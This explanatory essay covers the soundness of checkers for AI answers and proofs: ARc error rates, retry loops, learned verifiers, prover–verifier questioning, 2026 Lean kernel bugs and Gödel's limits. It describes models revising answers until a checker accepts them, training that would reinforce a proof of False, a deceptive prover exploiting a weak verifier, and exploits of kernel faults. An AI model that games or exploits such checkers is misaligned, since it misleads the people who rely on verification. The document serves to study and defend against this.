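Bayless and colleagues define soundness as the share of all checked answers that the checker does not wrongly accept. This rate differs from soundness in the sense used so far, because a checker can score well by accepting very little, and one that rejects everything scores 100%.

The score also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A checker that accepts everything would score 67% on ConditionalQA-logic, because a third of the answers are wrong. The same checker would score 99% on a chatbot that was right 99% of the time, which would meet ARc's target.

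ARc's 13 false acceptances can be reported as three different rates:

- They are 0.8% of all answers checked, which tells an operator how many wrong approvals to expect per thousand answers.
- They are 2.5% of the wrong answers, which is the best figure for comparing checkers, because it doesn't depend on how many wrong answers the test contains.
- They are 7.4% of the answers that ARc accepted, which matters most to a customer who sees the word "Valid" and wants to know whether to believe it.

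Papers sometimes use the same name for different rates. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a "false-accept rate" of 2%, meaning that 2 of 101 acceptances were wrong. The comparable figure for ARc is 7.4%, not 0.8% or 2.5%.

A customer's risk changes with the quality of the chatbot, even if the checker stays the same. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, r the checker's recall and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

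(1 − a)f / (ar + (1 − a)f).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, derives this formula for a checker that accepts every correct answer (r = 1), and shows that the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises as the model gets weaker. With ARc's strictest rates, under 2% of accepted answers would be wrong for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and about 39% for one that is right 20% of the time. With perfect recall and the same f, that 39% would fall to 9%. So low recall wastes correct answers and also leaves fewer of them to outnumber the wrong ones that get through.

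### What human review changes

Bayless and colleagues also tested whether people could improve a formal version of the airline's refund rules. They compared a version straight from the language model with one that people had spent several hours correcting with the help of ARc's findings. The test had 62 items, including sentences from the policy, questions and answers written by a language model, and others written by three people.

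| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without human review | 11 of 44 (25.0%) | 2 of 18 |
| With human review | 20 of 44 (45.5%) | 0 of 18 |

Human review almost doubled recall and removed the two false acceptances. A missing variable or a rule that ignores an exception can make a checker reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, so it makes sense that correcting these flaws would reduce both kinds of error. After the review, ARc still turned away more than half of the correct answers.

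The perfect score on wrong answers is weak evidence. A checker that accepted 15% of wrong answers would have about a 5% chance of rejecting 18 out of 18. The reviewers had also run some of the test items while correcting the policy, and only about a third were new. Some corrections may have been made to pass those particular items, which would make the score a poorer guide to how the checker handles other questions.

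It is also unclear how well review works for larger documents. ARc's translator produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page text. A reviewer could read each rule in structured English, but it would be much harder to see how hundreds of them interact.

### Revising an answer until it passes

Low recall matters less if the chatbot can revise a rejected answer and try again. But each retry is also another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts 2.5% of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts at least one of twenty independent wrong attempts is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

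Bayless and colleagues let a language model revise each rejected answer up to ten times, using feedback from whichever method had rejected it. The share of all answers that each method accepted changed as follows:

| Method giving feedback | Before revision | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% |
| Three judges, all agree | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% |
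| One judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| One judge, checking each part of an answer | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100.0% |

As the model revised its answers, single judges came to accept nearly all of them. Some revisions must have improved the answers, since the model could add a missing condition. But the panel of three judges accepted only 54.2% of the final answers that the part-by-part judge had passed, and ARc accepted only 9.6%.

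The panel rejected about 43% of the revised answers that ARc accepted. Many of these rejections may be mistakes, because the panel had also rejected 71% of the correct answers in the first test. The revised answers have no human labels, except for those to the 14 unanswerable questions, so we can't tell from this experiment how many were right.

ARc accepted an answer to one of those 14. With a false-acceptance rate of 2.5% and independent attempts, we would expect about three. The difference could be chance, but real attempts are also far from independent. A model that keeps making the same mistake will usually get the same verdict, but one that uses the feedback may find a weakness in the checker much faster than random attempts would.

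Repeated attempts also change which questions get an answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that the chance of getting a correct answer to a given question equals the chance that the checker accepts something times the chance that an accepted answer is right. If attempts are independent, making more of them raises only the chance that the checker accepts something. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a mixture of easy and hard tasks, where accepted answers are less often right overall as attempts increase.

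Suppose that half of all questions are easy, so that the model is right 90% of the time, and the other half are hard, so that it is right 10% of the time. The checker has ARc's strictest rates, and the model makes a fresh attempt after each rejection:

| Attempts allowed | Questions with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 14% |
| 20 | 75% | 22% |
| No limit | 100% | 30% |

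Most of the answers accepted on the first attempt are to easy questions. Further attempts add more answers to hard questions, and more than half of the accepted answers to those are wrong. A limit on attempts would work better if it depended on the errors than if it were fixed. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) proposes a statistical procedure that keeps the expected share of wrong answers among the accepted ones below a chosen level, even if the model adapts to the checker's verdicts. If it can't do that with as many answers as the user asked for, it returns fewer.

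### Learning to verify without accepting errors

Many checkers have no formal rules and are instead models that have learned from examples to recognise faulty reasoning. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (*Verify to Amplify*, 2026) work out how many mistakes such a checker must make while it learns, and how many more it must make if it is never allowed to accept a faulty step.

In this setting, the learner sees chains of reasoning one at a time. For each one, it says where the first faulty step is, or that there is none, and then an expert reveals the correct answer. Placing the first fault too late means accepting a faulty step, which is a soundness mistake, while placing it too early means rejecting a correct step, which is a completeness mistake. The learner starts with a list of n candidate verifiers and has to find the one that is perfect.

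If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can accept a step whenever most of the remaining candidates accept it, and reject it otherwise. Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of those candidates were wrong too, and it discards them. It therefore makes at most log₂ n mistakes, which means at most 19 with a million candidates.

A learner that must never accept a faulty step can't do this. It has to reject any step that even one remaining candidate rejects, since that candidate might be the perfect one. A false rejection may eliminate only one candidate, so the learner can make up to n − 1 mistakes.

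For some sets of candidates, no strict learner can avoid this. Suppose an AI system's proofs draw on 1,000 lemmas, exactly one of which is false. Each of the 1,000 candidate verifiers rejects a different lemma and accepts the rest.

1. A proof uses lemma 1. The candidate that rejects lemma 1 could be the perfect one, so the strict learner rejects the step.
2. The expert says that lemma 1 is true. The learner has made a completeness mistake and can discard only one candidate.
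3. The same happens with lemma 2, lemma 3 and so on. In the worst case, the learner rejects 999 true lemmas before it knows that the last one is false.

If the learner is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept every lemma until the expert tells it that one was false. From then on it knows which lemma to reject, so it makes one mistake instead of 999. Balcan and colleagues also assign a weight to each kind of mistake. In this example, the risk is worth taking if one false acceptance weighs less than 999 false rejections. If the false lemma would lead to a fatal medical decision, the strict learner may still be the better choice.

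How much a few soundness mistakes save depends on the set of candidates. For any set of a million, though, allowing even one keeps the total far below 999,999. Their general bound gives these limits:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of either kind that the best learner needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

A checker can also be strict without making more mistakes. Take a puzzle with 20 possible moves, each either legal or illegal. There are 2²⁰ candidates, about a million, for the set of legal moves. A learner that accepts only the moves it knows to be legal never makes a soundness mistake. Each false rejection teaches it another legal move, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. Every mistake rules out half of the remaining candidates, unlike in the lemma example, where learning that one lemma is true barely narrows down which one is false.

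The theorems assume that one of the candidates is perfect, which is a strong assumption. A designer who trains a language model as a verifier has no list of candidates and no reason to think that any version of the model would be free of errors. Even with this assumption, the theorems show that a checker that never accepts a wrong answer may have to reject many correct ones.

### How a verifier strengthens a weak generator

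A verifier can make a weak reasoning model much more reliable by checking each step before the model writes the next one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step, and a proof needs 20 steps. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the model tries again after each rejection, it needs two attempts per step on average, or about 40 in total.

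Balcan and colleagues prove that a learned verifier can achieve much the same. Their system gives the model a limited number of attempts at each step and returns "I don't know" if the model runs out. In the example above, 16 attempts per step keep the chance of running out below 1%. The system can also draw on several models, as long as at each step at least one of them has a reasonable chance of getting it right. One model might handle the calculus in a proof and another the geometry.

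An expert labels steps while the system trains on sample problems, and the verifier changes whenever it makes a mistake. The system then tests the resulting series of verifiers on new problems and chooses one with low error rates. The chance that the finished system gives a wrong chain of reasoning depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, and is zero if the verifier never makes any. Completeness mistakes add to the chance that the system answers "I don't know". The guarantee covers the whole process on a new problem, including repeated attempts, rather than only a single try.

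The proof needs several assumptions besides a perfect candidate:

- For most problems, the model must have at least a fixed chance of finding a correct next step, whatever correct steps came before. If it has no idea how to do step 12, the verifier can't help.
- A "correct" step must also make progress. Otherwise the verifier could approve 20 true statements that don't lead to the answer.
- New problems must come from the same source as the training problems.
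- The verifier must learn from its own interactions with the model. Records of how the model behaves with a perfect verifier are not enough.

The last assumption matters because a false rejection can lead to a false acceptance. A model might reason well until a verifier rejects one of its correct steps, and then often propose a particular faulty step. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so records of its work would almost never contain this fault. A verifier trained on those records would encounter the fault only after wrongly rejecting a correct step itself. Balcan and colleagues prove that for some models of this kind, training on such records leads to far more soundness errors than interactive training with the same number of examples. Asking the model to try again after a false rejection is therefore not always safe.

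### Testing an answer by questioning it

Computer scientists also use "soundness" and "completeness" to describe probabilities in *interactive proofs*, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier by answering its questions. Suppose a prover wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover always answers correctly, so the test is complete. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

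The rounds reduce the error because the prover has to pass every one. A chatbot that revises its answer until a checker accepts it has to pass only once, so more attempts increase the error.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) applies this idea to language models. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. Another model, the verifier, which is usually smaller, then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The exchange can continue for up to 12 rounds. An answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

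None of the mathematical guarantees carry over. The friend with the two balls knows exactly what a correct reply is, while a language model may accept a bad argument or reject a good one. Sedoc and colleagues therefore measured how often accepted answers were right. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set of expert questions. Their figures imply these rates:

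| Prover and verifier | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 84% | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 39% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 23% | 33% | 85% |

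On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 2 of 44 wrong answers as a verifier, but it also rejected almost half of the correct ones. Haiku 4.5 accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Sedoc and colleagues also tried a simpler method with the same prover, Sonnet 4.6. They asked it each question eight times and kept only the answers on which all eight runs agreed. Of those answers, 91.5% were right, compared with 84.2% of the answers accepted after questioning by Haiku. Questioning took about three model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods also catch different errors. On the 107 questions where both methods accepted the answer, 96.3% of the answers were right.

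On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku was more likely to accept a wrong answer from Sonnet than a correct one. Sedoc and colleagues think that it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 149 questions, and in a sample that small the reversal could easily be chance. Either way, Haiku's verdicts didn't help pick out correct answers. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better, but still only 59% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 31% of the rest.

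Sedoc and colleagues describe the collapse as a warning available to users who don't know the correct answers. But they detect it by comparing the accuracy of accepted and unaccepted answers, which requires an answer key. A user with new questions would first have to test the pair on similar questions whose answers are known.

The method also assumes that the prover defends the answer it rates as best. A deceptive prover could choose false claims that the verifier can't evaluate, the kind that Haiku seems to have accepted.

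## How sound are proof checkers in practice?

Proof assistants such as Lean come much closer to soundness than checkers of plain language. But Lean's official kernel was not strictly sound for at least part of 2026. In July and August, people working with AI models found ways to make it accept proofs of `False`, a sentence that is false by definition.

### A small program that checks everything

In Lean, Rocq and similar systems, only the kernel can accept a proof, whether it came from a person, a language model or a *tactic*, which is a program that builds proofs. Lean treats a statement as a type of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that takes a pair, a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns the pair in the opposite order. To check the proof, the kernel works out the function's type and compares it with the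 statement.

An error in a tactic therefore usually leaves the user without a proof rather than with a false theorem. For example, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 describe an error in the tactic `grind`, which could mistake two forms of the same value for different values. In one case it built a proof on that mistake, and the kernel rejected the proof.

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, use AI provers to verify cryptographic code. They write that because the kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness". That is only true if everything the kernel depends on is right:

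- **The kernel's code.** A missing check can let a bad proof through.
- **The axioms.** Lean has three standard ones, and a file can add more. Lean also fills any gap in an unfinished proof with a special axiom, so a theorem can look finished when an earlier one it relies on is not.
- **The statement.** A file could redefine "prime", and the kernel would then check a proof about the wrong numbers.
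- **The machine.** This includes the compiler, the memory and the library that does arithmetic on large numbers.

In Klaus and colleagues' pipeline, other tools first translate the code from Rust into Lean. A mistake in the translation could lead to a correct proof about the wrong program.

### Why one proof of "False" is fatal

Lean has a rule that turns a proof of `False` into a proof of any sentence. Mathematicians often use it to dismiss impossible cases, and it is harmless in a sound system. But if a fault lets through one proof of `False`, anyone can use the rule to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, or any open conjecture, or its negation. The checker is then complete but useless, because it accepts a proof of every sentence, true or false.

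When someone finds such a fault, any earlier proof that didn't use it remains valid, and rechecking the proof with the repaired kernel will confirm this. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, passes in the repaired version 4.35.0, according to Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers. So Mathlib's proofs did not depend on the faults that Lean's developers had fixed by then.

New proofs are a bigger worry if their producer is rewarded when they are accepted. Suppose a company trains a model by rewarding it for each proof that Lean accepts. One proof of `False` would earn the full reward on every problem, so if the model came across one, training would reinforce it. In Lean's reference manual, the developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs. They count unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

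### The kernel faults of 2026

In March 2026, a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of `False` that Rocq accepted, but none that Lean's official kernel accepted. Finding none in Lean turned out to be weak evidence that none existed.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had not been checking one kind of definition for undefined variables. Exploiting the fault required a *metaprogram* (code that runs while Lean processes a file) running in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's notes on the fix (2026), a malicious metaprogram in that position already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

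The next fault was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported it as issue #14576.

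Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the fault in a postmortem, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When one data type is defined inside another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. In doing so, it dropped some parts of the original definition before checking them, so an ill-formed expression there could go unnoticed. The error was in the code, not in Lean's logic, and the developers had a fix one hour after the report.

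Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda checked the part that the official kernel missed, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated fault that made it accept the bad expression. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of the nanoda fault. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had just become available.

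Versions 4.33.0 (10 August) and 4.33.1 (21 August) brought more fixes. Including the two from July, the notes for these releases label seven faults as soundness problems and an eighth as a possible one. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one of the seven, which was found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits for it.

That fault came from the harmless gap in Lean's equality test, which can accept A = B and B = C but reject A = C. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it had accepted and linked them. After accepting the first two, it would therefore accept A = C, which it rejected when the first two weren't stored. A crafted proof used these inconsistent answers to derive `False`. The repair, described in Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.1, makes the answer depend only on the two expressions being compared.

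The same notes show how easily a repair can be incomplete. The developers corrected a function that decides whether an expression is a statement, but a copy of the old code remained in another file and needed a separate fix.

People with stronger tools probably started looking harder for bugs in Lean's kernel in July, and the kernel itself is unlikely to have suddenly got worse. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. Counts of known bugs depend on how much effort went into finding them, so they are a poor guide to which system is safest.

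### Faults outside the kernel

Some of the faults fixed in August were in software that the kernel relies on. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory, and an attacker could use this to prove `False`. Lean's portable Linux releases also used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, that can give wrong results in rare cases.

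A false axiom can do the same damage even when the kernel works correctly. Lean lets a proof run a calculation as compiled code, which is faster, and accept the result as an axiom. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition on an extreme input. The security company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review, and used the resulting contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor showed the usual blue check marks beside the proof, but a list of the proof's axioms would have revealed the one added for the compiled calculation.

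Programs proved correct in Lean have similar limits. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved that decompressing any compressed data under a gigabyte gives back the original. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reported an attempt to break it. A Claude agent ran the library about 105 million times on automatically varied inputs, over roughly 19 hours. It found no memory faults in the library's own code, but it found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a memory fault in the Lean runtime that also affects other Lean programs.

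This is good evidence that verification works where people apply it. But a user runs the whole program, and the theorem covers only part of it. FlashProve, a system for proving which language model produced a given reply, has this gap. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers proved the protocol sound in Lean but don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree, so someone has to compare them by hand.

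### Testing the remedies

Lean's manual describes a series of checks, each stricter than the one before. Running several kernels goes a step further.

| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Finds gaps in this proof | Imported files and axioms |
| Listing the axioms | Finds gaps in earlier proofs, added axioms and compiled calculations | The honesty of imported code |
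| Replaying stored proofs | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel | The format of the stored files, and the kernel |
| Comparator | Finds altered statements and stops a proof's code from interfering | The intended statement, the sandbox and the kernel |
| Several kernels | Finds faults that only some kernels have | At least one kernel that rejects the bad proof |

Comparator checks proofs from untrusted sources. Someone first writes the intended statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where its code can't reach the rest of the machine, and exports the result as plain data. It compares the proved statement, and every definition the statement uses, with the trusted file, then checks the axioms and replays the proof through the kernel. When Lean community members discussed the design of such a tool in May 2025, Rute said that it could reject a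 few good proofs but must never accept a bad one, and that any failure should count as a kernel bug.

Comparator stopped the July fault that Hulin found, because the malicious code could no longer run alongside the kernel. It did not stop the Collatz fault, because the bad expression was part of the proof itself. The expression was still there after the export, and the kernel again failed to detect it on replay. At the time, Comparator used only the official kernel unless the user added another checker.

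Comparing statements works best when a trustworthy statement already exists. For a new claim about a piece of software, someone has to write that statement and make sure it matches what the user meant.

### What independent kernels are worth against an optimiser

Several people have written their own kernels for Lean, and comparing the kernels' results is the main defence against a fault in any one of them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one in 1,000 faulty proofs, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million.

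That calculation is reasonable for honest mistakes, but it doesn't apply to a search for invalid proofs that the checkers will accept. A search needs only one input that both kernels accept, and it can draw on knowledge of each kernel's code instead of trying proofs at random. Kumar's disproof was such an input. It put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted exactly where the official kernel never checked.

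Kernels can also share a fault. lean4lean, the checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, has the Collatz fault because its code for these data types is a port of the official kernel's. The release notes and the postmortem together give this picture of four faults from the summer:

| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data type (Collatz) | Affected | Not affected, but an old version had another fault | Affected |
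| Misjudging whether an expression is a statement | Affected | Affected | Probably not affected |
| Linked equalities | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |
| Overflowing memory counter | Affected | Not affected | Possibly affected, since it uses Lean's runtime |

Anyone who ran up-to-date copies of all three kernels would probably have caught the first two faults, since each fault was absent from one of the kernels. With a week-old copy of nanoda, though, all three might have accepted the Collatz disproof.

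Lean Kernel Arena provides a broader test. On 28 November 2026, it listed results for 36 checkers, written in languages ranging from Rust to COBOL, on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine, written in five different languages, accepted the same one. Two pairs among the six have closely related names and probably share much of their design, but that still leaves four apparently separate projects that made the same mistake. Writing a checker in a different language therefore doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the mistakes of other checkers.

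One of the six, vow-lean-kernel, was written entirely by an AI agent. Its Lean Kernel Arena page describes it as "sound-by-construction", but it accepted two invalid proofs. AI makes extra kernels easy to write, but they are useful only if their errors differ from those of other kernels.

The official kernel passed all 247 tests, which shows that it handles known attacks. This result can't be used to estimate how often the kernel accepts invalid proofs, because the tests are deliberately awkward cases and not a random sample of proofs. New attacks may also target something that no test covers.

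Requiring every kernel to agree also reduces completeness somewhat. lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs, but Lean Kernel Arena's page on the checker "lean4lean" lists seven valid ones that it wrongly rejected. The official kernel and most of the others accept one of these, a 1.5 GB proof about fluid equations, but it would be rejected if every kernel had to agree.

When an optimiser produces the proofs, it makes sense to keep one kernel out of the training loop and use it only for the final check. The model then gets no feedback from that kernel, so it can't adapt to the kernel's faults by trial and error. This protection is only partial if the kernel's source code is public, because a model can look for faults by reading it.

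### What now rests on these checkers

According to June slides from Lean (2026), its editor extension has been installed more than 250,000 times, and the companies that use Lean include AWS, Google and Microsoft. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results written out in Lean.

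Some results depend on the kernel more than others. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in about 13 million lines. If a kernel fault undermined the Lean proof, mathematicians would still have Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, which people have read and checked.

The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no such backup. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, and it would give mathematicians very precise estimates of how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, which also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. He published it as 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, with only a four-page note on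 the mathematics.

Volunteers began checking at once. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that by 21 November all the files had compiled and Lean's kernel had accepted a replay of every one. The main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and nanoda found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million declarations behind them. That day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) adds that a second build, without network access, produced exactly the same exported proof.

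The statement is among the parts least likely to contain an error. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition, and people read the definition to make sure that it matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

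On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with six kernels, and all six had accepted it by the next day. The kernels are not all independent, since two are versions of Lean's own kernel and lean4lean borrows some of its code. But two of the others, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow the sandbox, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the same checks inside one and got the same result.

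The proof could be wrong only if it exploited a fault in every one of these kernels and the rewritten version contained a similar exploit. That is very unlikely, though the rewrite would be stronger evidence if another company had produced it with another model. The mathematical content offers less reassurance than usual. Most mathematicians expected both the Collatz conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so a disproof of the conjecture was suspicious from the start, but a bogus proof of the hypothesis would not stand out in the same way.

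By late November, nobody could explain the whole argument in ordinary mathematical terms. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge describing the original code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize for a solution. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the proofs of those claims.

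## Can a checker prove that it is itself sound?

If a checker accepts everything its theory proves, and that theory is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, then the theory cannot prove that the checker is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory cannot prove even its own consistency, which is a weaker claim. People can still prove that a checker's code follows its rules, and that the rules are sound if some stronger theory is sound.

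### The second incompleteness theorem

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a theory T is consistent exactly when it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Proofs can be encoded as numbers, so the language of arithmetic can express T's consistency as the sentence Con(T), "no number encodes a proof in T of 0 = 1". The second theorem is that if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T). This theorem requires T to contain slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem does, but Peano arithmetic and ZFC both contain enough.

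The proof builds on the first theorem:

1. If T is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G.
2. The argument for step 1 uses only elementary facts about proofs, so T can carry it out. T therefore proves "if Con(T), then G has no proof in T".
3. T also proves that G is equivalent to "G has no proof in T". So T proves "if Con(T), then G".
4. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

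Step 2 takes most of the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first detailed proof did not appear until 1939, in a book by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and it covered only one theory.

A system's consistency can sometimes be proved in a stronger system. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because it can construct the set of whole numbers and show that the axioms are true of it. T can also prove some sentences that look like statements of its own consistency. Suppose we count a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller number, an idea from Rosser's version of the first theorem. T has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, with some number m, so a proof of 0 = 1 would count only if its number were no larger than m. T can check all those numbers and prove that none of them encodes such a proof. If T is consistent, the new definition counts exactly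 the same proofs as the old one, but T can't prove that the two definitions agree. So anyone who reads that a system has proved its own consistency should check how it defines a proof.

If a checker proved the consistency of its own theory using only that theory, its users should stop trusting it. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory can, because it proves every statement.

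### A consistent theory can prove falsehoods

A theory can be proved consistent by other means and still be unsound. For example, Peano arithmetic with the negation of its Gödel sentence added is consistent but proves a falsehood. Peano arithmetic proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" instead gives the same theory.

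Let p be a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one. If we add to Peano arithmetic an axiom saying that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves that p halts, though p never does. The enlarged theory also proves its own inconsistency, because it contains all the axioms of Peano arithmetic and so any proof of 0 = 1 from those axioms is also a proof in the enlarged theory.

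A checker built on this theory would accept "p halts" and never contradict itself. For any specific number n, it would also accept that p is still running after n steps. A user who watched p run would never see proof that the checker was wrong, because p could still halt later.

This theory is not *1-consistent*. A theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that some number passes a test that a finite calculation can carry out, some number really does pass. "p halts" is a claim of this form, so a user who relies on proofs that something will eventually happen needs a 1-consistent theory.

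### Löb's theorem

No theory of arithmetic can express its own soundness in a single sentence. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. But a theory T can express its soundness one sentence at a time. For each sentence S, the sentence "if □S, then S" expresses that S is true if T proves it, where □S means "S has a proof in T".

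Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if □S, then S", then T proves S. His proof uses three facts about any T with enough arithmetic:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- (b) T proves that if □(if A, then B) and □A, then □B.
- (c) T proves that if □A, then □□A.

Gödel's method of constructing sentences also supplies a sentence C that T proves equivalent to "if □C, then S". Suppose that T proves "if □S, then S". The proof goes as follows:

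1. By (a), (b) and the equivalence, T proves that if □C, then □(if □C, then S).
2. By (c), T proves that if □C, then □□C. Combining this with step 1 by (b), T proves that if □C, then □S.
3. By assumption, T proves that if □S, then S. So T proves that if □C, then S.
4. That sentence is equivalent to C, so T proves C. By (a), T proves □C.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves S.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when S is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(T). If T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

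Löb's theorem severely limits what a theory can prove about its own reliability. Suppose a checker's theory could prove the sentence "if this theory proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". By Löb's theorem, the theory would then also prove the conjecture itself. The same holds for every other sentence, so the theory can prove that its proof of a sentence would be correct only if it already proves that sentence.

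*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the same argument outside arithmetic, to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. In the logic of knowledge, □S means "the agent knows S". This logic satisfies (a), (b) and (c) and assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, so if the language allows self-referential sentences like C, every sentence becomes provable. The standard logic of belief assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction. This is the agent's counterpart of Con(T), and it also leads to inconsistency. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic must give up one of the three conditions, the self-referential sentences, or the assumption that the agent's beliefs are true or consistent.

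### Using a stronger theory

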